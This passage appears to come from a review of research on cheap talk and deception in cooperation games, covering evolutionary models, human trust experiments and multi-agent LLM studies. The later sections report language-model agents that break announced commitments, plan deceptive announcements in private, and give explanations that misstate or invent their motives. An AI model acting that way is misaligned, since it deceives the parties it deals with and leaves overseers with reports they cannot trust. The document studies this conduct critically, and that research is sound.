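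McNally and Jackson model conditional cooperators, which try to cooperate only with each other, open defectors, and deceivers, which defect but give up some payoff to hide it. In the example they plot, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 and raises the other agent's by 1.5. Conditional cooperators mistakenly cooperate with open defectors 20% of the time. If a disguise works 80% of the time, and cooperators make their usual mistakes when it fails, deceivers receive cooperation in 84% of their meetings with cooperators. Before subtracting what they give up for the disguise, deceivers average 1.26 from these meetings, compared with the 1 that cooperators get from each other. Deceivers can therefore invade if the disguise lowers their payoff by less than 0.26. If it works only half the time, they average 0.9 and cannot invade even if the disguise doesn't lower their payoff at all.

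Deceivers depend on exploiting cooperators. Once they have replaced the cooperators, their disguise still uses resources but no longer fools anyone. Open defectors, which don't maintain a disguise, then replace them, leaving a population with neither cooperation nor deceivers.

Deceivers can last if their disguise works less well as they become more common, perhaps because cooperators get more practice at spotting it. McNally and Jackson try the simplest version, in which the chance that a disguise works equals the share of agents that are not deceivers. With the payoffs above and a disguise that lowers a deceiver's payoff by 0.1, their formulas give a stable population of half cooperators and half deceivers. With a reduction of 0.2, cooperators make up about 68%. If the reduction is less than 0.05, no mix can survive, and the population again ends up as open defectors.

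McNally and Jackson also looked for the pattern in 24 species of primates. They scored each species from 0 to 3 by whether its members form coalitions, share food and care for each other's young. Species with higher scores had more reports of deception, even after the researchers allowed for brain size, how closely the species are related, and how much scientists had studied each one. Most of the reports are anecdotes, however, and McNally and Jackson describe the comparison as initial support rather than an authoritative test.

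They also point out that an animal can deceive without holding any beliefs about the effect of its behaviour. The same is true of the strategies in these models. The models can show when deceptive behaviour spreads, but not whether an agent plans one thing while announcing another.

### Why deceivers can do better when deceit costs more

Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, studied the same three strategies in a population where agents deal only with their neighbours. Conditional cooperators detect an open defector with probability p, in which case they defect as well. They always cooperate with a deceitful defector, which pays γ (gamma) in every encounter for its disguise. A third number, r, measures the temptation to defect. Averaging over successful and failed detection gives these payoffs to the agent named on the left:

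| | Against an open defector | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a deceitful defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open defector | 0 | (1 − p)(1 + r) | 0 |
| Conditional cooperator | −(1 − p)r | 1 | −r |
| Deceitful defector | −γ | 1 + r − γ | −γ |

Suppose first that agents meet at random across the whole population. Deceivers displace cooperators if γ is less than r, and cooperators displace deceivers if γ is greater than r. Open defectors always displace deceivers, because the two get the same from each other except that maintaining a disguise reduces the deceivers' payoff. Open defectors also always displace cooperators if p is below r/(1 + r), which is about 0.23 when r is 0.3. If p is higher but still below 1, whichever of these two is common enough at the start displaces the other.

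All three strategies can coexist in this population if γ is less than r and lies between (1 − p)r(1 + r) and p(1 + r). With r at 0.3 and p at 0.8, for example, γ must lie between about 0.08 and 0.3. A free disguise (γ = 0) never satisfies this condition, so cooperation cannot last when agents meet at random and can lie for free, however good cooperators are at spotting open defectors.

Szolnoki and Perc then placed the agents on large grids, where each agent plays with its four neighbours and tends to copy those with higher payoffs. When r is 0.3, detection is perfect and disguise only slightly reduces a deceiver's payoff, the three strategies spread across the grid in waves, with cooperators displacing open defectors, open defectors displacing deceivers, and deceivers displacing cooperators.

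In most of this three-way contest, deceivers become more common as the cost of their disguise, γ, rises. A higher cost slows their replacement of cooperators, but this leaves more cooperators to displace the open defectors, which are the deceivers' main competitors. The deceivers' share keeps rising with γ until the open defectors die out. Beyond that point, a higher cost only hurts the deceivers, and once γ exceeds about 0.4 only cooperators remain.

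Better detection can fail to help cooperators for a similar reason. When γ is 0.2, cooperators cannot survive if p is very low. Once all three strategies are present, further increases in p reduce the number of open defectors, but deceivers replace them and the cooperators' share hardly changes.

With a stronger temptation (r = 0.7), better detection can harm cooperators. At some intermediate values of p, cooperators take over the entire grid because open defectors are still effective enough to eliminate the deceivers, and the cooperators then eliminate the open defectors. At higher values of p, the open defectors are too weak to eliminate the deceivers, which survive alongside the cooperators.

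These surprises come from the assumption that a paid disguise always works. Raising p helps cooperators catch only the defectors that don't hide. Szolnoki and Perc say that if cooperators could also see through the disguise, its cost would simply be a disadvantage. A marketplace for AI agents that improves only its checks for known offenders may resemble their model. One that also improves its checks on agents with good credentials is closer to McNally and Jackson's model, in which a disguise can fail.

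### Signals that wear out

In the models so far, it is clear from the start which agents look cooperative. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) instead begins with 100 meaningless signals, each with a random cost between 0 and 0.5. Every agent inherits a tendency to send certain signals and a list of signals whose senders it will cooperate with. The signals therefore acquire meaning only through how other agents respond to them.

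In a social dilemma where agents meet at random, cooperation persists but never becomes the norm. In the most common encounter, one agent cooperates and the other defects. A signal spreads as long as others cooperate with its senders, even if sending it lowers their payoff by a fair amount. As it spreads, defecting against its senders becomes worthwhile, so cooperation fades and another signal takes over. In a stag hunt, where agents gain nothing by exploiting a cooperator, they settle on a few signals that lower the sender's payoff only slightly, and nearly all agents cooperate.

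Abolhasani and colleagues also tried to reproduce these results with equations that track only how common each signal is and how many agents cooperate with it. The equations reproduced the stag hunt results. In the social dilemma, they predicted that cooperation would vanish, because they treated an agent's signal as unrelated to its response to signals. A new signal actually starts out within a small group that tends to cooperate with it, and defectors take time to catch up. Adding a bonus for rare signals to the equations restored cooperation.

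The bonus shows that protecting new signals is enough to sustain some cooperation, but the researchers chose its size rather than deriving it. The bonus for cooperating with a rare signal was up to 1.4, which is large in a game where defecting gains 1 or 2. Their account predicts that a phrase or badge that wins trust should lose its value once enough others have copied it, which could be tested with data over time.

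*Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler form of talk. Before each encounter, an agent either sends a cooperative signal, which doesn't reduce its payoff, or stays silent. It then decides whether to cooperate based on whether the other agent signalled, which gives eight possible strategies. Agents usually copy successful neighbours, but occasionally one "explores" by switching to a random strategy.

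On a grid of 2,500 agents, cooperation was highest when agents explored about once per thousand updates. With much less exploration, the population kept defecting. When agents explored about once per hundred updates, random switching broke up groups of cooperators before they could grow. Exploring once per ten thousand updates produced large rises in cooperation, followed by collapse and long periods of defection.

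Each boom begins when agents that signal, and cooperate only with other signallers, spread among the defectors. Agents that signal but cooperate with everybody then replace them, because they avoid the small penalty for the reasoning needed to follow a condition. Sobkowicz's cooperators similarly dropped their defences when they no longer seemed to need them.

The agents that end the boom stay silent, defect on agents that signal, and cooperate with other silent agents, so silence works as their secret handshake. Silent agents that always defect then exploit them, and the cycle starts again. Checking a marketplace only for broken announcements would miss this kind of exploitation, because the exploiters never announced anything.

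In this model, sending a message does not reduce an agent's payoff, but lying does. An agent that signals and then defects on everybody incurs a penalty for complex reasoning, while one that signals and cooperates with everybody does not. Song and colleagues suggest that a small penalty might stabilise cooperation by making exploitation unprofitable. A large penalty also eliminates the conditional cooperators, which incur it too, and cooperation then fails.

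Cooperation also depends on which agents can meet. When any agent could meet any other, cooperation failed completely without exploration and barely rose with it. In networks where a few agents had very many contacts, cooperation was already high without exploration, and exploration only reduced it. A marketplace where any agent can contact any other looks more like the first case, so the benefit of exploration probably doesn't carry over to it.

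### Agents that learn to choose partners

Reinforcement learners, unlike the agents above, change their behaviour in response to rewards. (Language-model agents that revise their bids from round to round do something similar.) In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), each learner estimates how much future reward each action will bring, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another at random. Before each game, it chooses a partner based on what every other agent did in its last game. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

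The learners went through four phases:

| Training episodes (approximate) | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| Up to 2,500 | To defect, while they were still poor at choosing partners |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | To pick partners that had just cooperated, mostly in order to exploit them |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | To retaliate against defectors, after which mutual cooperation became the most common outcome |
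| After 15,000 | To cooperate in most encounters, with most agents copying their partner's last action |

The ability to choose partners at first helped exploiters, who used it to find agents to exploit. But cooperators were also chosen more often, which gave them more chances to meet other cooperators. With some luck and random experimentation, cooperation began to benefit them.

Most agents eventually adopted tit-for-tat, cooperating with a partner whose last action was to cooperate and defecting otherwise. These agents and unconditional cooperators usually both had clean records, so exploiters could not tell them apart, and choosing a partner with a clean record became risky for exploiters. But tit-for-tat did not earn the highest payoff in the third phase, because punishing a defector put a defection on the agent's own record, which made others less likely to choose it. Unconditional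 cooperators avoided this penalty and still benefited from the punishment. In earlier work on partial records, Heller and Mohlin found the same weakness in records that include defections against defectors.

Every learner saw the others' actual actions, and none could make a promise, hide an action or change its name. The results therefore show that partner choice can support cooperation when the record is true, but they do not show whether it can when agents choose partners by their stated intentions. Even a true record of one action is easy to exploit, because an agent could cooperate once to attract a partner and then defect. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) points out that the earlier experiments left this possibility unexplored. The 2019 learners could hardly have planned this strategy, since they chose how to play based only on their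 partner's last action.

The 2023 simulations used a longer record, so one good deed could no longer make up for a long history of defection. An agent's reputation rose by 1 when it cooperated, fell by 1 when it defected, rose by 2 when it punished a defector, and fell by 3 when it punished a cooperator. Depending on the version, agents could punish their own partner, an agent in another game, or both.

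Reputation and partner choice did not produce cooperation on their own. When punishing a defector gave the punisher a net loss of 3, agents never learned to punish, and cooperation failed in every version. When the researchers raised the reward for punishing so that the punisher had a net gain of 2, agents learned to cooperate in every version, including those with random matching. Cooperation was highest when agents could punish both their partners and others, but total reward was highest when they could punish only their partners, because they wasted less reward on punishing cooperators.

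It is unclear why partner choice was enough in 2019 but not in 2023. The 2023 populations had five agents rather than about twenty, each choice of partner lasted ten rounds instead of one, and training ended after 2,000 episodes. The 2019 learners were still mostly defecting after 2,000 episodes, but episodes in the two studies are not directly comparable, and the 2023 researchers report that 2,000 was enough for behaviour to settle in theirs. The 2019 result seems to depend on details of the set-up.

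The later simulations also depended more heavily on accurate records. All agents had complete and accurate reputations, and the simulation program recorded who had defected and paid the punishers accordingly. A real marketplace would need someone to establish who broke a deal before it could pay anyone for punishing the culprit, and a deceiver would have a strong incentive to dispute the finding.

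## Experiments with people who choose partners by what they say

The reinforcement learners in the last section chose partners based on the partners' past actions. People often know only what a stranger has told them, and economists have paid people to choose partners on that basis in the laboratory. If people reasoned like the players in the trust game, they would learn nothing from promises.

### Why people keep promises that nobody enforces

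Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, ran a one-shot trust game at the University of California, Santa Barbara. If the chooser stayed out, both players got $5. If the chooser entered, the partner could either take $14 and leave the chooser nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gave the chooser nothing on a 1 and $12 otherwise. A chooser who got nothing couldn't tell whether the partner had taken the $14 or rolled a 1.

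In some sessions the partner could first write the chooser any message they liked. Charness and Dufwenberg also repeated the experiment with a payment of $7 to each player if the chooser stayed out, which made entering less attractive.

| Payoff for staying out | Messages | Choosers who entered | Partners who rolled | Pairs that did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | No | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 | Yes | 74% | 67% | 50% |
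| $7 | No | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | Yes | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Messages helped only when partners sent them. When choosers wrote to partners instead, 39% of partners rolled, about as many as with no messages.

Of the 91 partners who could write, 48 promised to roll or said they would, and 79% of them did. Only 33% of the others rolled. A roll was worth $10 to the chooser on average, so entering was worth about $7.90 after a promise and $3.30 without one. Promises were informative because nearly half the partners didn't make one, although doing so wouldn't have reduced their earnings. Part of the gap is probably because people who meant to roll anyway were more willing to promise. But that can't explain why more partners rolled in the sessions with messages than in those without.

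Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is that people feel guilty when they let others down. In their model, a partner rolls if 14 − 10γτ is less than 10, where γ (gamma) is the partner's sensitivity to guilt and τ (tau) is the partner's guess of the probability the chooser assigns to a roll. If γ is 0.5, the partner rolls only when τ is above 0.8, and a promise can raise τ above that. The partners' guesses fit the model. In the $5 sessions where partners could write, those who rolled guessed on average that choosers expected 73% of partners to roll, compared with 45% among those who didn't roll.

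In *Why do people keep their promises*, Vanberg (2008) ran an experiment to test this explanation against a simpler one. He found that changes in what others expect cannot account for the effect of promises, and concluded that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake. Fear of being watched doesn't seem to be the reason, because *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results when the experiment was repeated under a double-blind procedure. On either account, people keep promises because of their own motives, and a program may have no equivalent.

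### What happens when senders compete

*Communication in context* (Casella, Kartik and colleagues, 2018) compares promises made with and without competition between senders. A sender has $10 to divide with a chooser. If the chooser stays out, each gets $2. Before the chooser decides, the sender states how many dollars it will give, from 0 to 10, but it may later give any amount. In the competitive version, two senders make private offers, the chooser plays with one of them or with neither, and a rejected sender gets $2.

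The researchers ran eight rounds in a laboratory with 189 people, who got no feedback between rounds, and a single round online with 994 people for a tenth of the money. Competition raised the average offer from $4.90 to $5.90 in the laboratory and, on the same scale, from $4.75 to $5.15 online, but it had no significant effect on what senders actually gave. Choosers didn't expect significantly more money, and they were about as willing to play as before. They evidently discounted the higher offers without becoming more suspicious of senders in general.

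Casella and colleagues sum up the change as "6 is the new 5". Without a rival, few senders offered $6, and more than half of those who did gave nothing. With a rival, $6 was a common offer in the laboratory, fewer than a fifth of the senders who made it gave nothing, and senders who offered $6 gave about as much on average as those who offered $5. Laboratory choosers who saw a $6 offer most often expected $5. Online participants took offers more literally, and 44% of choosers who saw a $6 offer expected exactly $6.

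In a simple model, competition between senders can make a higher promise normal. Some senders always give what they offered and the rest always give nothing. If choosers always accept $5, an honest sender without a rival has no reason to offer $6, so only liars would offer $6. Once there is a rival, an honest sender who offers $5 may lose to somebody offering $6, so some honest senders offer $6 too, as do all the liars. If one in six of the people offering $6 is a liar, the offer is worth $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, the same as a $5 offer made only by honest senders.

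In this model, the chooser picks the $6 offer over the $5 offer between two-thirds and three-quarters of the time, and neither gains nor loses by doing so. The chooser in the earlier five-candidate example, who always took the highest promise, did much worse than they would have by picking at random. The results differ because some honest senders in this model also raise their offers. The model only works if more than five in six senders are honest.

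The model doesn't explain the offers of $7. These made up 21% of offers in the laboratory when senders had rivals, even though they didn't persuade choosers and the senders who made them gave little. At that rate, a chooser facing two senders would see at least one offer of $7 in more than a third of rounds. A chooser who simply picked the largest offer would often end up with a bad partner.

Competition left senders about as generous as before, perhaps because choosers knew nothing about the senders' past behaviour. According to the literature review in *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange*, competition can remove most trust problems when choosers have even minimal information about past behaviour.

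### Choosing between people and AI

In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) let people choose between human candidates and bots running GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In each round, a chooser with 10 points sent the same question to two candidates and read their replies. The chooser could then keep the points or invest them in one candidate, who received 30 points and could return any share of them.

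Everyone was anonymous and the pairings changed every round, so choosers could learn how candidates behaved in general but could not track any one candidate. The three experiments had 975 human participants in groups of 15 players. In the mixed groups, five of the ten candidates were bots.

In the groups without bots, candidates promised a particular return in about 60% of their replies but often returned less, especially in later rounds. Choosers believed the promises at first and then learned to discount them, so overall they expected an average of 12.8 points and candidates returned 12.3. Casella and colleagues' laboratory participants had discounted high offers from the first round, without any feedback. The type of participant may explain some of the difference, because Jiang and colleagues recruited online, and Casella and colleagues' online participants also took offers more literally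 than their laboratory participants did.

The bots were better partners than the people. In the first experiment they returned 19.1 points on average against 11.4, and they consistently kept their promises. Their replies were also much longer, at about 120 characters compared with 48. Yet choosers who weren't told which candidates were bots didn't favour them:

| Experiment | Bots' identity | Rounds | Chose a bot | Chose a person |
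|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hidden | All nine | 41% | 45% |
| Second | Disclosed | First two of ten | 36% | 53% |
| Second | Disclosed | Last five of ten | 54% | 39% |
| Third | Hidden | Last nine of 18 | 50% | 41% |

In the remaining rounds, choosers kept their points.

When identities were hidden in the first experiment, choosers expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from people, although the real gap was almost eight points. Jiang and colleagues fitted a learning model to these expectations and concluded that choosers credited people with the bots' generosity and blamed the bots for people's broken promises. Choosers also did not use the length of the replies to identify bots. Always picking the longer reply would have found a bot in 95% of the rounds that offered one, but choosers found one in only 63% of them, even in the second half of the game.

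Disclosing which candidates were bots made choosers less likely to pick them at first, but more likely later. In the opening rounds, choosers avoided bots even though they expected at least as many points from them as from people, so expected points don't explain the reluctance. With experience, choosers came to believe the bots' promises but still discounted those made by people. The third experiment, which ran for 18 rounds, confirmed this pattern. When identities stayed hidden in that experiment, choosers also eventually picked people less often, but they mostly kept their points instead.

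Human candidates didn't try to win back partners by returning more points. They faced a social dilemma, since each would have had to give up points to improve a reputation that all of them shared. In the second experiment, they returned less as the game went on.

People benefited from choosing bots because these particular bots were generous. Jiang and colleagues gave their bots the rules and a personality, but no advice on how to play and no chance to learn from earlier rounds. Four of the five other language models they tried also returned more than people did. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players who faced one opponent labelled as AI and one labelled as human kept an average of 5.37 points in deals with the "AI" and 5.26 in deals with the "human", not a clear difference. None of these experiments tested a bot whose owner wants it to earn as much as possible.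 Such a bot could benefit from the trust that generous bots had built up under the same label.

### When one conversation is enough

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied longer relationships, in which people could not choose or leave their partner. Their 234 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other got nothing. After each round the game had an 80% chance of continuing, and everybody played seven games. Most played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, knew it was an AI, and faced a fresh copy in each game, with no memory of earlier ones.

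| Partner | When they could chat | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Never | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | 69% |

Participants' rate of cooperation with GPT-5.2 rose from 49% without chat to 84% with one conversation, and further conversations added less than one percentage point. But an earlier experiment between people, with a very similar design, found that continued conversation raised cooperation further.

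Talking hardly changed GPT-5.2's behavior. It cooperated in at least 98% of first rounds even when nobody could talk, while only 50% to 65% of its human partners did. Cooperation and mutual defection can both last in a repeated game, and people learned from the conversation which to expect. GPT-5.2 then did what they had agreed, so they had little need to restore cooperation in later conversations. When cooperation did break down, the human had defected first in more than 80% of cases in every treatment.

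The comparison is weakened because the sessions without chat took place in Birmingham, while the other GPT-5.2 sessions took place in Lancaster. Anwar and Georgalos don't expect this to matter, since both laboratories recruited similar undergraduates and used the same procedures. A change of city also seems unlikely to produce a rise of 35 percentage points.

They also report that participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. These figures combine messages from people and GPT-5.2. By the paper's counts, people wrote only about 14 of the roughly 560 threats in the treatment with chat before every round, and a similarly small share of the promises to cooperate if the other player did. The finding is therefore mostly about GPT-5.2, which kept its promises to cooperate but punished less often than it threatened to.

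### What may carry over to AI agents

GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 kept most of their promises to cooperate, and guilt isn't needed to explain the results of either experiment. Jiang and colleagues think their bots' generosity comes from training models to suit human preferences, and warn that companies may train future agents for other aims. An owner can tell an agent to maximise profit more easily than they can instruct an employee to stop feeling guilty.

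Even among people, the motive to keep a promise depends on how they decide what to do. *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver* (Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2017) found that teams promised to cooperate as often as individuals but, unlike individuals, did not keep their promises. The teams first decided what to do and then used their messages to support that decision. An agent that plans for profit and then writes its sales pitch might behave the same way. Choosers trusted teams about as much as individuals, so they may also be slow to notice if AI agents stop keeping their promises.

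Discounting may be harder to carry over to AI agents. An offer of $6 can safely mean $5 only if both sides understand it that way, and AI models differ even in whether they treat an announcement as binding. A hiring agent that took every number literally would choose the offers of $7.

Agents could learn from experience to discount promises, as Jiang and colleagues' choosers did, but those choosers had unusually good feedback. After every round they saw what both the candidate they chose and the one they rejected had decided to return. A hiring agent normally sees only the work of the agent it hired. It also has to remember what it saw. If it started each job with no memory of earlier ones, as GPT-5.2 started each game, it would believe the same inflated promise every time.

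## Experiments on whether AI agents do what they announce

GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 usually did what they had told people they would do. Models follow their announcements much less often in experiments where the other players are AI agents, whether real or only described in a prompt. But the deviation rates in these studies count any action that differs from the announcement, including some that help the other players.

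### Six games with announcements

Shi and colleagues used the same six games in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* and *When Agents Lie*. Players hear everyone's announcements and then choose their actions in private. With five players, the rules are:

| Game | Options | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Diners | Cheap or expensive dish | Enjoyment of the dish ($5 or $10) minus an equal share of the bill (dishes cost $2 or $8) |
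| Bar | Go or stay at home | Going pays $10 if fewer than half go, and otherwise loses $5; staying at home pays nothing |
| Volunteering | Volunteer or not | Volunteers get nothing; the others get $1 if anybody volunteers and lose $5 if nobody does |
| Fishing | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Players keep their catch, but if the total exceeds 15 they all get nothing |
| Public goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens | The pool grows by half and everyone gets an equal share; players keep the tokens they hold back |
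| Weakest link | Give 0 to 5 units of effort | Three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice the player's own |

Two of these games are social dilemmas in which selfish play always earns a player more. The expensive dish gives a diner $5 more enjoyment but adds only $1.20 to their share of the bill, and a player who contributes a token gets back only 0.3 tokens. In weakest link, a player who expects full effort from the others does best to give full effort too. The announcement "I will give 5" is therefore self-committing, like Susan's announcement about the restaurant.

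### When researchers assign the announcement

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, each model played alone. The researchers told it what it had supposedly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked what it would do. They tried every combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five, asked each question five times, and used the most common answer. Averaged over nine models, the answer differed from the assigned announcement 56.6% of the time.

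A model that ignored its announcements would break them more often than that. Each possible announcement came up equally often, so such a model would match its announcement by chance half the time in the first three games, which had two options, and a sixth of the time in the other three, which had six. It would therefore break 50% of its announcements in the first three games and 83% in the others, an average of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7% at each of the three group sizes.

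| Model | Broke its assigned announcement | Share of those cases in which its explanation didn't acknowledge the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 56% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 70% |

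A rate near 66.7% suggests that the announcement had little influence on the model's choice, not that the model lied. But in the bar game with three players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of its assigned announcement every time, although in half of those cases it would have earned more by keeping to it.

Shi and colleagues also sorted the broken announcements by who gained, assuming the other players kept theirs. Suppose three players are fishing, so the lake can bear a total catch of nine. The model announces two fish and the others announce four each, for a total of ten. If everybody catches what they announced, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. If the model catches one fish instead, it breaks its announcement, prevents the collapse and earns 1.

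Models deviated in 72.9% of the cases where they could gain by it without harming the group, and in 38.4% of the cases where they could gain at the group's expense. They made sacrifices for the group in 27.7% of the cases that allowed it, and deviated without benefit to themselves or the group in 19.3%. Some of the deviations that benefited no one were probably mistakes or failed gambles.

The measure of harm is rather lenient. In the fishing game it depends only on whether the lake survives. If it does, a model that announces one fish and takes five counts as harmless, even though the false announcement might harm another fisher who had planned around it.

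The diners game is closer to the trust game, because the only profitable way to break an announcement is to promise the cheap dish and order the expensive one. Five of the nine models did this every time, in all three group sizes. Llama-3.3-70B rarely did, but whenever its assigned announcement was the expensive dish, it ordered the cheap one. Its successor, Llama-4-Maverick, behaved much the same way with announcements it wrote itself.

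### Whether models notice that they break a promise

GPT-5.1 scored how far models' explanations for 20,428 broken announcements acknowledged the change. The explanations failed to acknowledge it in 54% of all cases, or 42% without the two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Only four of the nine models failed to acknowledge the change in more than half of their cases. These counts support a weaker claim than Shi and colleagues' conclusion that most of the models break promises without showing any awareness of it.

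An explanation that omits the promise is also weak evidence that the model overlooked it, because the model was prompted to keep its reasoning brief and some companies filter the reasoning text before researchers see it.

Two of the paper's examples show how unreliable such explanations can be. The researchers assigned Qwen3-30B an announcement of zero fish. The model wrote that catching more would violate its promise, so zero was the best choice, but its recorded action was to catch five. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also assigned zero, caught five and explained that it had announced zero "to encourage others to catch more". The researchers had chosen that announcement, so the model invented a motive for a decision it never made. Since a model can invent a motive afterwards, its written account of a plan should also be read with some caution.

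### Plans, announcements and actions

*When Agents Lie* let the models write their own announcements. Five agents played each game for ten rounds. In each round, they wrote private plans, took turns announcing an action, and then acted. They then saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and the prompt for the next round included those ratings. Shi and colleagues ran each combination of models and game 20 times.

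They define the premeditation rate as follows:

Premeditation rate = broken announcements that already differed from the private plan ÷ all broken announcements

If agents break 100 announcements, and in 80 of those cases the plan had already named a different action, the rate is 80%. With six options, an agent can plan one action, announce a second and take a third. The formula would count this as premeditated, but according to the paper's text it doesn't count.

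This table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran the same model, with the premeditation rate in brackets:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Volunteering | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Fishing | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
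| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Each model's honesty varied by game. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% in the weakest link game to 61.9% in the volunteering game, and Llama-4-Maverick ranged from 10.2% in the fishing game to 98.6% in the bar game. A hiring agent that tested a model in one kind of deal would learn little about its honesty in another.

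Across all 18 combinations, about 79% of the broken announcements were premeditated. The main exceptions are in games where it makes sense to wait and see what others do. An agent may sincerely announce that it will volunteer, then hear four others volunteer and decide it isn't needed. GPT-5.2 broke 29% of its announcements in the volunteering game but had planned hardly any of those breaks.

Agents also sometimes misreported their intentions but then did what they had announced. In the bar game, Claude's announcement differed from its plan but matched its action in 22% of cases, none of which would be included in a count of broken announcements.

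### Honesty and cooperation can come apart

In the diners game, GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick agents broke their announcements at nearly the same rate, but in opposite ways. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, earning $2.00 each per round. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, earning $2.99 each, so their false announcements did not exploit anyone.

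Misleading announcements can also leave everybody worse off. In the first round of the volunteering game, nearly all the Llama agents said they would volunteer, but none did, so they all lost $5. In the bar game, they nearly always announced that they would go and then stayed home, perhaps because each was trying to keep the others away. They earned about $0, although two of them could have earned $10 each.

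Claude's behaviour in the diners game shows that agents can become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the first round, every Claude agent announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. In the second round, 6% of their announcements were false, and the rate stayed below 30% after that. But they still earned $2.00 a round, which means they kept ordering the expensive dish and now usually announced it.

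In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude agents both became more honest, but their earnings show a difference that their rates of broken announcements don't. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last, while its earnings slipped from 5.12 to 5.03. Everybody gets 5 if nobody contributes, so the GPT-5.2 agents had mostly stopped announcing contributions they didn't make. Claude's rate fell from 100% to 8% and its earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so its agents were contributing more.

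### One Llama agent among four others

When Shi and colleagues mixed models in the same group, large differences in earnings appeared in the diners game. A single Llama-4-Maverick agent did badly in the company of four agents running either of the other models:

| The other four agents | The Llama agent announced | Llama agent's earnings per round | Earnings of each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
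| GPT-5.2 | First | $0.82 | $2.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | Last | $0.23 | $2.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First | $0.02 | $2.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Last | −$0.10 | $2.67 |

The agents split the bill equally, so their earnings differ only because of what each one ordered. An agent that orders the cheap dish while the other four order the expensive one loses $1.80, and the others earn $3.20 each. If all five order the expensive dish, they earn $2.00 each. The Llama agent's earnings of $0.02 and the Claude agents' earnings of $2.62 are consistent with the Claude agents always ordering the expensive dish and the Llama agent ordering the cheap one in about 52% of rounds.

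Shi and colleagues argue that this happens because Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts to it, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk. A Llama agent that receives four promises to order the cheap dish therefore orders it too, then helps pay for the expensive dishes the others order.

Their detailed results only partly fit this. When the Llama agent announced first, the Claude agents broke 14% of their announcements, while the Llama agent broke 55% of its own. The Claude agents mostly told it, truthfully, that they would order the expensive dish. The GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements, so if believing false promises were the main problem, the Llama agent should have lost more to them than to the Claude agents, but it lost less.

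A simpler explanation is that the Llama agent kept the habit it had among other Llama agents of announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. The habit does harm only in groups where some agents don't share it. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Llama treats announcements as binding, because five Llama agents that did would have ordered the expensive dish after hearing one another announce it.

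The models still differed somewhat. The Llama agent's orders matched the GPT agents' announcements 52% of the time, compared with about 39% expected by chance, and the Claude agents' announcements 55% of the time, compared with 49% by chance. The GPT and Claude agents ordered the expensive dish whatever the Llama agent announced. So the Llama agent seems to have responded to announcements a little and the others hardly at all, but this difference accounts for only part of the Llama agent's losses.

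The pattern reversed in one case, when two Llama agents joined three GPT agents. The Llama agents earned $4.38 each and the GPT agents only $1.53. These earnings imply that the GPT agents ordered the cheap dish about nine times in ten, although they always ordered the expensive one in all-GPT groups. Neither explanation predicts this. Two Llama agents among three Claude agents still earned far less than the Claude agents, so the reversal depends on the other agents' model as well as the number of Llama agents.

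A gap in earnings also doesn't prove that anyone lost. In the bar game, a Claude agent that played with four Llama agents and announced last earned $8.51 more per round than they did. The Llama agents stayed at home and earned nothing, as they did in all-Llama groups, while the Claude agent went to an empty bar.

### Does the protocol produce the lies?

*When Agents Lie* reports a premeditation rate near 100%, but the agents may have planned to deceive because the experiment suggested it. The paper's prompts instruct each agent to maximise its outcome, then ask separately what it plans to do and what it will say in public. Separating the two questions might well give the idea of saying something different to an agent that hadn't thought of it.

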